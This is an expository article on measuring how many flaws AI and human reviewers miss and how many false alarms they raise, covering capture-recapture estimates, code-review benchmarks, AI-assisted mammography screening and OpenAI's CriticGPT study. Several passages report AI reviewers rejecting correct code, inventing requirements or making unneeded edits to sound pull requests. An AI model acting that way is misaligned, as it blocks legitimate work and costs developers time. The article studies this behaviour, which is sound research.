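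The formula fails completely when the reviewers have nothing in common, because it divides by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on working with AI tools, uses a correction by Chapman that adds one to each count, then subtracts one from the result. In its example, one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 defects:

(0 + 1) × (12 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 12

This implies that no defects remain, which is implausible. A reviewer that found nothing provides no information about how many defects the other one missed.

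Gadrich and Katriel also propose a method for when nobody can match the two reviewers' findings. It uses only the number of flaws each reviewer found in each of many items. If some items have more flaws than others, both counts will tend to be high on the same items, and the strength of that relationship can be used to estimate how many flaws the reviewers miss. In simulations with an average of 10 flaws per item and recalls of 40% and 70%, the simpler version of the method gave an average estimate of 10.5 from 100 items, with a standard deviation of 2.5. With 500 items, the average estimate was 10.1 and the standard deviation was 1.0.

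The method could suit open-ended reviews of papers, where matching is difficult. But it assumes that the number of flaws varies between items only as much as a Poisson distribution allows. If some papers are much worse than others, the two counts will be more strongly correlated, and the estimate will be too low.

### Flaws of unequal difficulty

More elaborate versions of capture-recapture allow some flaws to be harder to find than others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*, sort them into four models:

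| | Reviewers equally skilled | Reviewers differ in skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws equally hard to find** | M0 | Mt |
| **Flaws differ in difficulty** | Mh | Mth |

The two-reviewer formula falls under Mt because it allows the reviewers to differ in recall but treats all flaws alike. According to a review that Wang and colleagues cite, software researchers have studied two estimators for Mh and one for Mt most often, and have had the most success with them.

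One of the Mh estimators, the jackknife, relies on the number of flaws that only one reviewer found. *Crowdtesting* (2018) gives its simplest form:

estimated total = flaws found + (reviewers − 1) / reviewers × flaws found by only one reviewer

In the running example, the reviewers found 78 flaws, 46 of which were found by only one reviewer. The estimate is 78 + 46 / 2 = 101, which is almost exactly right, but only by coincidence. Song's pair found 85 errors, 50 of which only one model caught, so the estimate is 110, while the true total is 150. With two reviewers, the estimate can never exceed 1.5 times the number of flaws found. That limit is 127.5 for Song's pair, still well below the true total.

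An Mth estimator uses more of the pattern. Wang and colleagues apply it to crowdtesting, in which companies pay many people online to test an app. In their worked example, six batches of test reports contain 12 different bugs, and 7 of these appear in only one batch. Counting repeats, there are 22 detections. The first step estimates coverage, roughly the share of all detections that the known bugs account for:

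coverage = 1 − 7 / 22 = 0.68

If all bugs were equally easy to find, the total would be 12 / 0.68, or about 17.6. But one bug appears in five of the six batches while most appear in only one, which suggests difficulty varies a lot. The estimator calculates this variation (here 0.62) from how often bugs recur and adds a correction of 7 / 0.68 × 0.62, or 6.4. The final estimate is 24 bugs, twice as many as the testers reported. The simple jackknife would give 17.8 from the same reports.

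Wang and colleagues tested their system on 218 crowdtesting tasks and reported a median error below 3% for predictions made in the second half of a task. The task records contain only bugs that some tester eventually reported, so they can't show how well the system predicts bugs that everyone missed.

Having too few reviewers is another obstacle. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (Kläs, Nakao and colleagues, 2008) summarizes earlier work on software inspections and puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors. Most comparisons of one person with one model have far fewer reviewers.

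Running a model four times doesn't solve the problem. In the example, two runs of the stronger reviewer find 70 flaws each, and 65 of them are the same, so the formula gives a total of 75.4. Together the runs have found 75, so the estimate implies that almost none are left, even though 25 remain. Repeated runs can help estimate how many flaws a model would eventually find, but they contain no information about flaws it never finds.

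Even that more modest estimate can fail. Paina and colleagues fitted several models to the ten Luna runs. A model in which every finding has the same chance of appearing in a run estimates a total of 7,577, barely more than the 7,472 Luna had already reported, and fits the data very badly. A model in which the chances vary within a fixed pool of findings also fits badly. The only model they couldn't reject combines a core of findings that recur with an endless supply of rare ones. Since a project has a finite number of bugs, an endless supply of findings must eventually consist mostly of false alarms, so a capture-recapture estimate from unchecked findings has no real total to converge on.

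Paina and colleagues also used how quickly the fixes tailed off to estimate how many of the original bugs maintainers would eventually fix. Three standard curves fitted the 18 months of fixes fairly well and gave similar forecasts for the first five years, from about 5,200 to 5,900 bugs. Their estimates of the eventual total differed widely, with one curve giving about 13,000 and another about 748,000, because the data contain almost no information about bugs that take decades to surface.

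## False alarms and over-rejection

A reviewer that rejects everything catches every flaw the stronger reviewer missed, so it gets the highest possible count of unique catches. But its rejections give no information about the work. To rank reviewers, researchers therefore also have to count false alarms, which are reported flaws that aren't real or rejections of sound work.

In *VerifierBench* (2026), AI agents wrote programs, called verifiers, to decide whether an agent had completed a task correctly. Most wrong rejections of valid solutions came from verifiers that rejected every solution.

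### Why the test set needs sound work

A reviewer that rejects everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of flawed items. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing code-review benchmarks for not measuring precision, the share of a reviewer's findings that are real flaws. But each of the 584 pull requests in its own benchmark contains a known defect, so a reviewer should approve none of them. CRBugBench also has no items that a reviewer should approve.

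The sound items also need variety. *VerifierBench* examined 16 verifiers that wrongly rejected valid solutions. The agents had tested eight of them only on valid solutions that the faulty check allowed, so the fault never showed. For the other eight, no valid test solution had ever fully passed.

### Four catches and 93 false alarms

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, of which 50 are flawed. The stronger reviewer catches 40 of the flaws and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 sound items (2%). The weaker reviewer catches 25 flaws, including 4 of the 10 that the stronger reviewer misses, and wrongly flags 95 sound items (10%).

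If the two reviewers' false alarms are independent, the stronger reviewer has already raised about 2 of the weaker reviewer's 95 false alarms, and the other 93 are new. Somebody then has to check about 23 sound items for each extra flaw the weaker reviewer finds.

Flagging a tenth of all items at random would also produce about 93 new false alarms, and would catch 1 of the 10 missed flaws. The weaker reviewer does better than that, so it has some skill. *ACT as Human* (2025) compares AI models that look for errors in labelled data against a baseline of random flagging, and the models raised fewer false alarms across six datasets.

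Beating random flagging isn't enough, because the stronger reviewer could also flag more items. Suppose that lowering its threshold for objecting raises its catches to 44 but adds 38 false alarms.

| Arrangement | Flaws caught (of 50) | Sound items flagged (of 950) | New false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger reviewer alone | 40 | 19 | – |
| With random flagging of a tenth of items | 41 | 112 | 93 |
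| With the weaker reviewer | 44 | 112 | 23 |
| Stronger reviewer alone, lower threshold | 44 | 57 | 9.5 |

Adding the weaker reviewer catches no more flaws than lowering the stronger reviewer's threshold, and it produces 55 more false alarms. The weaker reviewer's 4 unique catches are still real flaws, and they may differ from the 4 that the lower threshold catches. If they do, the weaker reviewer could still catch flaws that the stronger reviewer misses at the lower threshold, and researchers would have to repeat the comparison with the stronger reviewer at that threshold.

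### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

The general rule is to compare the pair with the stronger reviewer alone when both raise the same number of false alarms, or when following up their findings takes the same amount of work. In the example, the stronger reviewer should keep flagging items until it has also raised 112 false alarms. If it had caught fewer than 44 flaws by then, the weaker reviewer would be helping.

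The threshold for flagging a flaw is easy to change when a reviewer scores each item. With a ranked list of findings, people can read further down the list, and with a language model, researchers can change the prompt. OpenAI's critic-model study traced the resulting trade-off between catching flaws and raising false alarms.

Follow-up time is the better basis when some false alarms take seconds to dismiss and others take hours. At 15 minutes each, the 93 new false alarms in the example would take about 23 hours to clear, or nearly six hours per extra flaw. That might be worthwhile for a flaw in a pacemaker but not in a hobby project.

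The number of false alarms per extra catch also depends on how common flaws are. If half of the 1,000 items were flawed and both reviewers kept the same catch and false-alarm rates, the weaker reviewer would add 40 catches and 49 false alarms, or 1.2 false alarms per catch. If only 10 items were flawed, it would add 0.8 catches on average and 97 false alarms, or about 121 per catch. A reviewer that objects too readily will therefore raise far fewer false alarms per extra catch on a test set with equal numbers of flawed and sound items than in most real work.

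### How often AI reviewers reject correct code

Over-rejection is a reviewer's tendency to reject sound work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured it with more than 1,400 short programs, half of them correct and half buggy versions of the same programs. Five language models read each program and its task description and said whether the code met the requirement, without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. The longest also asked the model to explain a "no" and fix the code. These are the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks:

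| Model | Correct code rejected, yes/no only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted, yes/no only | Buggy code accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

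With the longer prompt, GPT-4o caught the last 4 buggy programs but also rejected 77 more correct ones, or about 19 for each additional buggy program caught. If only 5% of programs were buggy, as in the worked example, the same rates would mean rejecting about 370 more correct programs for each additional buggy one caught.

The longer prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. The models may have become more likely to object once they knew they would have to offer a fix. In nearly half of the 4,190 wrong rejections that came with an explanation, the model claimed that the logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Some of these rejections may still be fair, since a short task description can have more than one reasonable reading.

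Newer models that can run code do much better. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. All the changes had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong. The table counts the few malformed verdicts as rejections.

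| Model | Effort | Wrong changes rejected (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 18 | 2 |
| | Medium | 29 | 2 |
| | High | 30 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 19 | 2 |
| | Medium | 22 | 3 |
| | High | 28 | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 12 | 2 |
| | Medium | 20 | 7 |
| | High | 27 | 4 |

Opus caught 11 more wrong changes at medium effort than at low effort without rejecting any more correct ones, which is a real improvement. Haiku caught 8 more at medium effort, raising its catch rate from 22% to 36%, but its rejection rate for correct changes rose about as much, from 6% to 20%. The extra effort apparently just made Haiku more likely to reject changes, whether or not they were correct. Counting only catches would have made the two models' gains look similar. With only 35 correct changes in the sample, part of the increase in Haiku's false rejections could be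 chance.

Opus's false-alarm rate of 6% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 19%, and it depends on how the changes were labeled. Under the original labels, Opus at high effort rejected 5 of 30 correct changes. After seeing the verdicts, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11, which reduced the count to 2 of 35. They acknowledge that correcting labels at that stage can favor the reviewer. In most of the 27 false alarms in the table, reviewers objected to behavior that the project's official fix shares, so some may be reasonable criticisms that the maintainers didn't act on. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI review to decide whether to accept code.

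Asking a model to fix problems as well as report them can turn false alarms into unnecessary edits. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave coding agents five correct pull requests and told them to review the changes and fix any problems. Depending on the model, the agents edited the code in 64% to 100% of runs. When they were told instead to fix an external checker's findings, and there were none, they left the code alone. The sample is tiny, an unnecessary edit may do no harm, and Wynter's company sells the checker.

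### Wrong rejections of mathematical answers

Over-rejection also occurs in mathematics, but many AI reviewers accept too readily instead. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, reports that one model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Most model-based verifiers lean towards accepting, according to the review. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to correct ones in every pairing of models tested.

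Measuring false rejections as a share of all answers, rather than of correct answers, can also understate the problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a language model checking 500 answers wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. The 81 are 16.2% of all the answers. But at least 168 answers were wrong, so at most 332 were correct, and the model rejected at least 24% of those.

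Some apparent over-rejection is justified. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), an AI critic rejected 181 of 195 solutions that had reached the correct answer. Human reviewers checked eight of those rejections and agreed with all of them, because a solution can reach the right answer through invalid steps. But in *ProofCouncil* (2026), a critic rejected every version of a proof that human referees judged correct, with only minor revisions needed. A count of rejections doesn't separate justified rejections from false alarms, so someone has to check at least a sample of the rejected work.

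### Adoption as a substitute for checking

Checking every finding by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers instead measure how often developers act on the findings. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions that AI reviewers made, compared with 56.5% of the 25,673 that people made. The gap was about as wide for suggestions about defects alone (16.7% against 53.7%).

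AI and human reviewers each made about 14,500 suggestions that developers adopted. But the AI reviewers also made about 73,400 suggestions that developers didn't adopt, or about five for every adopted one. Human reviewers made about 11,200 of these, or about 0.8 for every adopted one.

An AI reviewer can find a real problem even when developers don't adopt its suggestion, so not every unadopted suggestion is a false alarm. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that someone had replied to. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code. In another 24.0%, the developer had fixed the issue a different way, so the AI reviewer had probably found a real problem. Other developers preferred a different style or postponed the change. Even an incorrect suggestion may come from a reviewer that found a real bug but proposed a bad fix.

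If 28.7% of all the unadopted suggestions were incorrect, about 24% of the AI reviewers' suggestions would have been incorrect, far fewer than the 83% that went unadopted. However, at least 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended without a reply, and these may differ from the ones that received a reply. Developers may have ignored many of them. A human reviewer is harder to ignore, especially one who can refuse to merge the code.

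Adoption can also overstate a reviewer's accuracy, because developers sometimes accept bad advice. Zhong and colleagues also count a suggestion as unadopted if its pull request wasn't merged, regardless of whether the suggestion was good. Adoption is a useful measure of how much developers used a reviewer's suggestions, but it can't replace checking whether the findings were right.

### Three readers of the same mammograms

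Breast-cancer screening provides unusually good data on false alarms because programs record which women they call back for further tests and what those tests find. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) independently. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that added an AI system as a third reader for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital.

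None of the three readers saw another's result. If any of them flagged a mammogram, two radiologists who could see the AI system's output discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Recalled women who still seemed likely to have cancer after further imaging had a biopsy. Since every flag led to a discussion, Dembrower and colleagues could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

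| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

When AI replaced one radiologist, screening found 11 more cancers and recalled 84 fewer healthy women. A comparison needs no adjustment for false alarms when one arrangement does better on both counts. Using AI required 868 more discussions, but one fewer radiologist had to read each of the 55,581 mammograms.

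Subtracting rows gives the cancers that only one side caught and the false recalls that came with them. The AI system flagged 1,898 women whom neither radiologist had flagged. The discussions led to recalls for 87 of them, and 19 had cancer, or 3.6 false recalls per extra cancer. The radiologists flagged 2,840 women whom the AI system had not flagged. Of these, 855 were recalled and 23 had cancer, or 36 false recalls per extra cancer. The numbers of extra cancers are similar, but the radiologists had ten times as many false recalls for each one.

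Part of that difference comes from the discussions, in which radiologists dismissed 95% of the flags that only the AI system had raised and 70% of those that only radiologists had raised. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that they were inclined to dismiss a flag when they knew two colleagues had seen nothing. The dismissals kept the AI system's false recalls low, but some of the dismissed flags may have been real cancers. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues also reported in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that cancer was more common among women recalled after a flag by AI than among those recalled after a flag by a radiologist.

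The AI system and one radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI system alone, with 45 more false recalls for each additional cancer. Lowering the AI system's threshold might have found as many cancers with fewer false recalls. The trial can't show whether it would have, because a lower threshold would flag additional women whom no reader had flagged, and nobody examined those women for cancer.

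### Cancers that nobody flagged

Of the 55,581 women, 49,579 had no flag from any reader and therefore no further tests, a gap called partial verification. The radiologists and the AI system both found 227 of the known cancers. The radiologists alone found another 23, and the AI system alone found another 19, but the number that all three readers missed is unknown.

Capture-recapture would put the total at 250 × 246 / 227, or about 271, which implies that all three readers together missed only two cancers. So few misses are very unlikely. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data in which screening with two readers found about 70% of cancers. If the two Stockholm radiologists also found 70%, there were about 357 cancers in total, and all three readers missed 88 of them. The AI system would then have found 69% of all cancers, compared with 91% of the known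 ones.

Doctors later diagnose some of the missing cancers between screenings. These are called interval cancers, and Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to find them. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, reports cancer rates of 0.64% to 0.71% in studies that counted only cancers found at screening and 0.71% to 1.22% in those that included interval cancers, although the studies also covered different populations.

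*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study that followed women for 39 months, reports that its AI system flagged 6.5% of all women. According to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*, the system had flagged 25% of the interval cancers, while random flagging at the same rate would have flagged only about 6.5% of them. But a flag doesn't guarantee that further tests would have found the cancer, which may have been too small or in a different part of the breast.

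An Australian study shows that such catches can be worth little. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, an AI system found about the same share of cancers as radiologists (67% against 68%) but wrongly flagged 19% of healthy women, compared with 3% for radiologists. For every 1,000 women, it flagged 0.72 interval cancers that radiologists had missed, but also at least 150 healthy women they had cleared, which is more than 200 for each of those cancers. Replacing one radiologist with this system and having someone settle disagreements reduced recalls slightly, but also lowered the number of cancers found from 6.97 to 6.37 per 1,000 women.

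Partial verification also affects studies of code or research papers if experts check only the findings that a reviewer reported. These experts can examine a random sample of the items that nobody flagged, whereas doctors can't justify biopsies for thousands of apparently healthy women. But the sample has to be large. In the example of 1,000 items, the two reviewers leave 844 unflagged, and 6 of those are flawed. A random sample of 100 unflagged items would miss all 6 almost half the time.

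## People editing a critic model's review of code

A person who finds fewer flaws than an AI reviewer can still help by deleting its false alarms. The founding experiment on this kind of teamwork was OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), which trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code. It compared CriticGPT's reviews with those of paid programmers, and with reviews that programmers produced by editing CriticGPT's drafts. The results apply to 2024 models. Reviewing agents now explore whole projects, and the best one in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* finds about 72% of the known bugs.

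OpenAI wanted better ratings for training ChatGPT. People rate its answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters overlook a bug, training rewards buggy code. As ChatGPT improved, its mistakes became subtler, so raters overlooked more of them.

### An earlier experiment with summaries

The idea of training a model to write critiques came from an earlier OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked people to find faults in summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by a model and could adopt any of them with a click. A third of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted.

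People with the model's critiques found 45% of the planted flaws, compared with 27% for people without them (each figure has a standard error of about 5 points). The share of their critiques that the summary's writer judged valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without), which suggests they didn't raise their score simply by adopting everything on the model's list. The model's critiques were less often helpful than people's, so this may be a case of a weaker reviewer's findings helping a stronger one. However, the experiment didn't measure how many planted flaws the model found alone, so it doesn't show which was stronger.

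Across all summaries, people with help from the model reported about 50% more faults than people without it. They adopted about as many critiques from the model as unassisted people found in total, so they wrote only about half as many of their own. The model's list probably already included some of the faults they would otherwise have found themselves, but they may also have searched less once they had the list.

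### Two sets of bugs

McAleese and colleagues built two test sets from programming questions and ChatGPT's answers, mostly in Python. The questions and answers came from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

For one set, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review. They also had an AI critic review the altered code three times, and were supposed to check that it missed the bug at least once. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly. Even when followed, the rule mostly removes bugs that the critic almost always finds. A bug that the critic catches half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing (1 − 0.5³), and one that it catches 95% of the time has a 14% chance. The rule still favours people in the comparison, because nobody removed the bugs that people almost always find.

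CriticGPT had an advantage of its own on this set. Most of its training examples contained bugs that contractors had planted in the same way, so it could have learned what contractors tend to plant. ChatGPT had no such training, which makes its score a cleaner comparison with people.

The other set contained natural bugs in ChatGPT's answers. A rater had given each answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. This set favours people even more directly, because a person had already found every bug in it. The bugs were also easier to spot and less severe than the planted ones. The critics belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the code, so they may have shared some of the weaknesses that produced the bugs.

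### Who reviewed and who scored

The human reviewers were contractors who also rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. In the team condition, the review form already contained the model's comments. The contractor could keep, reword or delete each comment and add new ones.

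Contractors from the same pool then scored the reviews. They saw four reviews of the same code side by side, without knowing who had written them, and never scored their own. They also saw a description of the known bug. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated whether a review:

- included the known bug
- covered all the clear and severe problems, which the study calls comprehensiveness
- contained at least one nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint
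- contained at least one invented bug.

Raters agreed with each other most on whether a review included the known bug, so that is the most reliable of the four measures. The question about invented bugs is crude, because a review with one invented bug could get the same score as a review with five.

### What the models and the teams found

ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, though the paper shows the catch rates only in a bar chart. Raters preferred the models' reviews to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors did worse, in order of importance: they wrote fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the programming library involved, and some of the bugs were hard. McAleese and colleagues add that some people could surely beat these models.

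The results for teams come from the natural bugs. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts wrote much more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The edited reviews had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than reviews by contractors working alone.

Raters preferred the teams' reviews to unassisted people's in 60.4% of comparisons (69% confidence interval 58.0% to 62.8%), and CriticGPT's own reviews to unassisted people's in 62.8% (60.5% to 65.1%). 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. So there is no sign that raters liked CriticGPT's reviews better after a person had edited them.

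OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of the study, describes the 60% as the share of cases in which people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help". The figure is how often a review written with CriticGPT's help was preferred to one written without it, and it doesn't mean that people with help found 60% more bugs or 60% of all the bugs.

### Filtering and catching

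When contractors edited a draft, they often left comments unchanged or deleted them, reworded them less often, and seldom added any. The teams were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT but invented fewer bugs, so people seem to have contributed mainly by removing the stronger reviewer's false alarms.

Filtering out false comments takes less skill than finding bugs. If a comment claims that a function crashes on an empty list, a programmer can test the claim in a minute and delete the comment if it's wrong, even if they would never have found the real bug 20 lines further down. Filtering still saves follow-up time, and it removes comments that can mislead people. OpenAI reports that raters sometimes made mistakes in their own ratings after reading about an invented bug.

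A team can be only as comprehensive as the model alone even if the editor catches new bugs, because the editor may also delete comments about real ones. If a model finds 70 of 100 bugs, and the editor wrongly deletes 5 of them and adds 5 others, the team still finds 70, the same number as if the editor had left the draft alone. The small number of additions suggests that what happened was closer to leaving the draft alone, but the paper doesn't report how many of the added or deleted comments were about real bugs.

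As with any assisted review, the contractors' few additions don't show what they would have found on their own. Someone who reads four plausible comments may decide the job is done and stop looking.

The experiment did produce better evidence on this point. Contractors and models separately reviewed code with the same planted bugs, and raters scored whether each review included them. Someone with the data could fill in the two-by-two table and count the bugs that only contractors caught. The paper reports only the overall comparison, and OpenAI didn't release the dataset.

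### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

A longer review is more likely to include any given bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that lets them choose the balance. It relies on a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how highly people would rate a review. The procedure has four steps:

1. CriticGPT has to start by quoting a piece of the code, which forces it to comment on something. It writes four versions.
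2. The reward model scores the versions, and the best two go forward.
3. CriticGPT has to quote another piece of code and continue each of the two, again in four versions. After three such rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate reviews.
4. The procedure picks the candidate with the highest total:

total = reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose one candidate review scores 1.5 and comments on two passages, and another scores 1.0 and comments on five. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.5, so the shorter review wins. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so the longer one wins. The four settings in the study produced reviews that quoted an average of two, three, four and five passages.

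Each setting gives one point on a chart of comprehensiveness against the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks, and the points form a curve. Along this curve, the model can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other. McAleese and colleagues report that the teams' reviews lie beyond the curve, meaning they were more comprehensive than the model's reviews at the same rate of invented bugs and nitpicks.

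This is the best evidence in the study that the contractors contributed something, because it amounts to a comparison at an equal false-alarm rate. A lower length modifier would also have reduced the number of invented bugs, but the critic would have found fewer real ones too. The contractors must have been better than the reward model at telling real bugs from invented ones.

The result holds only for this curve. The study didn't try filtering with a second model that tested each comment by running the code, which might work as well as a contractor. The comparison also doesn't include the cost of the contractor's time. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between missed and invented bugs would be best for training ChatGPT.

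OpenAI later settled the balance differently for a product. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was meant for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. Its successor, part of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, can read the whole project and run code. They accepted that it would miss some more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. In their view, a comment is worth making if this sum is positive:

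P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. If a real bug would take up 60 minutes later, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If the bug would take up only 20 minutes, the chance has to be at least 60%.

When a reviewer leaves out its doubtful comments, a person has less to filter. But some filtering is still needed, since authors change their code in response to only 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments inside OpenAI. Some of the other comments may have been correct but not worth acting on.

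### Rechecking answers rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that people had missed. They took a large number of ChatGPT answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of them not about code, and had CriticGPT review them. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person rated the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the person said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers as severely.

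The 6% works like a repeat-run control for people, but the gap between 24% and 6% is hard to interpret. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, whereas the 6% comes from a second rating without that selection. If CriticGPT had objected to half of the answers, the downgrades would amount to 12% of all answers. There was also no answer key, so a convincing but false critique could persuade a rater to mark down a sound answer, and that downgrade would count as a success.

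Even if every downgrade was right, the check covers only errors that people missed and the model caught. It provides no information about flaws that a person finds in an answer the model approved.

### A test with a correct answer

One experiment in the paper's appendix tested whether critiques helped people identify correct code. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, only one of which passed the official tests. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly change their accuracy.

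McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was unfair to the critic. ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a passing solution to these hard problems, while the critic got one attempt at reviewing it. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure. But this is the only experiment in the paper that scores people's decisions against an objective result, and its result was negative. In the main results, people who start from a draft write reviews that other contractors rate as more comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues assume that such reviews lead to better training data, and say that testing this directly would have been too expensive.

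The code in the main experiments was also short. None of it spanned several files, and a reviewer could point to where each bug was.

### Developers who start from an AI review

A later experiment shows more clearly how a draft changes what people look for. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, six in Java and the same six in Python. About three quarters of the issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were functional bugs. Twenty-nine developers wrote the 72 reviews in the analysis, 24 under each of three conditions. They started from nothing, from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), or from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves but told the developers that the reviews were generated automatically.

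| Average per review | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues that the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues in total but no more of the planted ones. The median share of planted issues found was 50% with or without the review. ChatGPT's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted issues before anyone edited them, so the developers added few. Two other developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra ones people found on their own averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra ones averaged 1.6, so most of what the AI review contributed was minor.

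The fourth row of the table, which is the final count minus the issues kept, shows the same effect as the experiment with summaries. Developers found 7.7 issues when they worked alone and only 4.7 when they had ChatGPT's review. Some of the difference must be issues that ChatGPT had already listed, but the developers also seem to have searched less. Developers working alone found 50% of the planted issues. If those with ChatGPT's review had found half of the 58% that ChatGPT missed, their final reviews would have contained about 71% of the planted issues, but they contained about 50%. Either the developers and ChatGPT found almost exactly the same issues, or the developers didn't look as hard outside the places ChatGPT had pointed to.

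The locations of the developers' comments support the second explanation. Reviews written from scratch together covered 484 different lines of code, while those that started from ChatGPT's review covered 371. Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers concentrated on the places the supplied review had flagged. If so, an AI review can keep a second reviewer from catching flaws that the AI missed.

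These developers also filtered out few issues. They kept 81% of the issues ChatGPT raised overall (Tufano and colleagues give an average of 89%), whereas OpenAI's contractors often deleted issues. When given the complete review, the developers kept practically everything, which was the right decision but doesn't show whether they checked the review.

The experiment is small, and Tufano and colleagues warn that it may have too few reviews. Its estimate for the effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted issue is almost zero, but the 95% interval runs from halving the odds to doubling them. For an issue that developers find 50% of the time, that is a range of 33% to 66%. The extra time wasn't statistically significant either. Tufano and colleagues also cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, with 85 participants, in which seeing existing comments helped reviewers find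 certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

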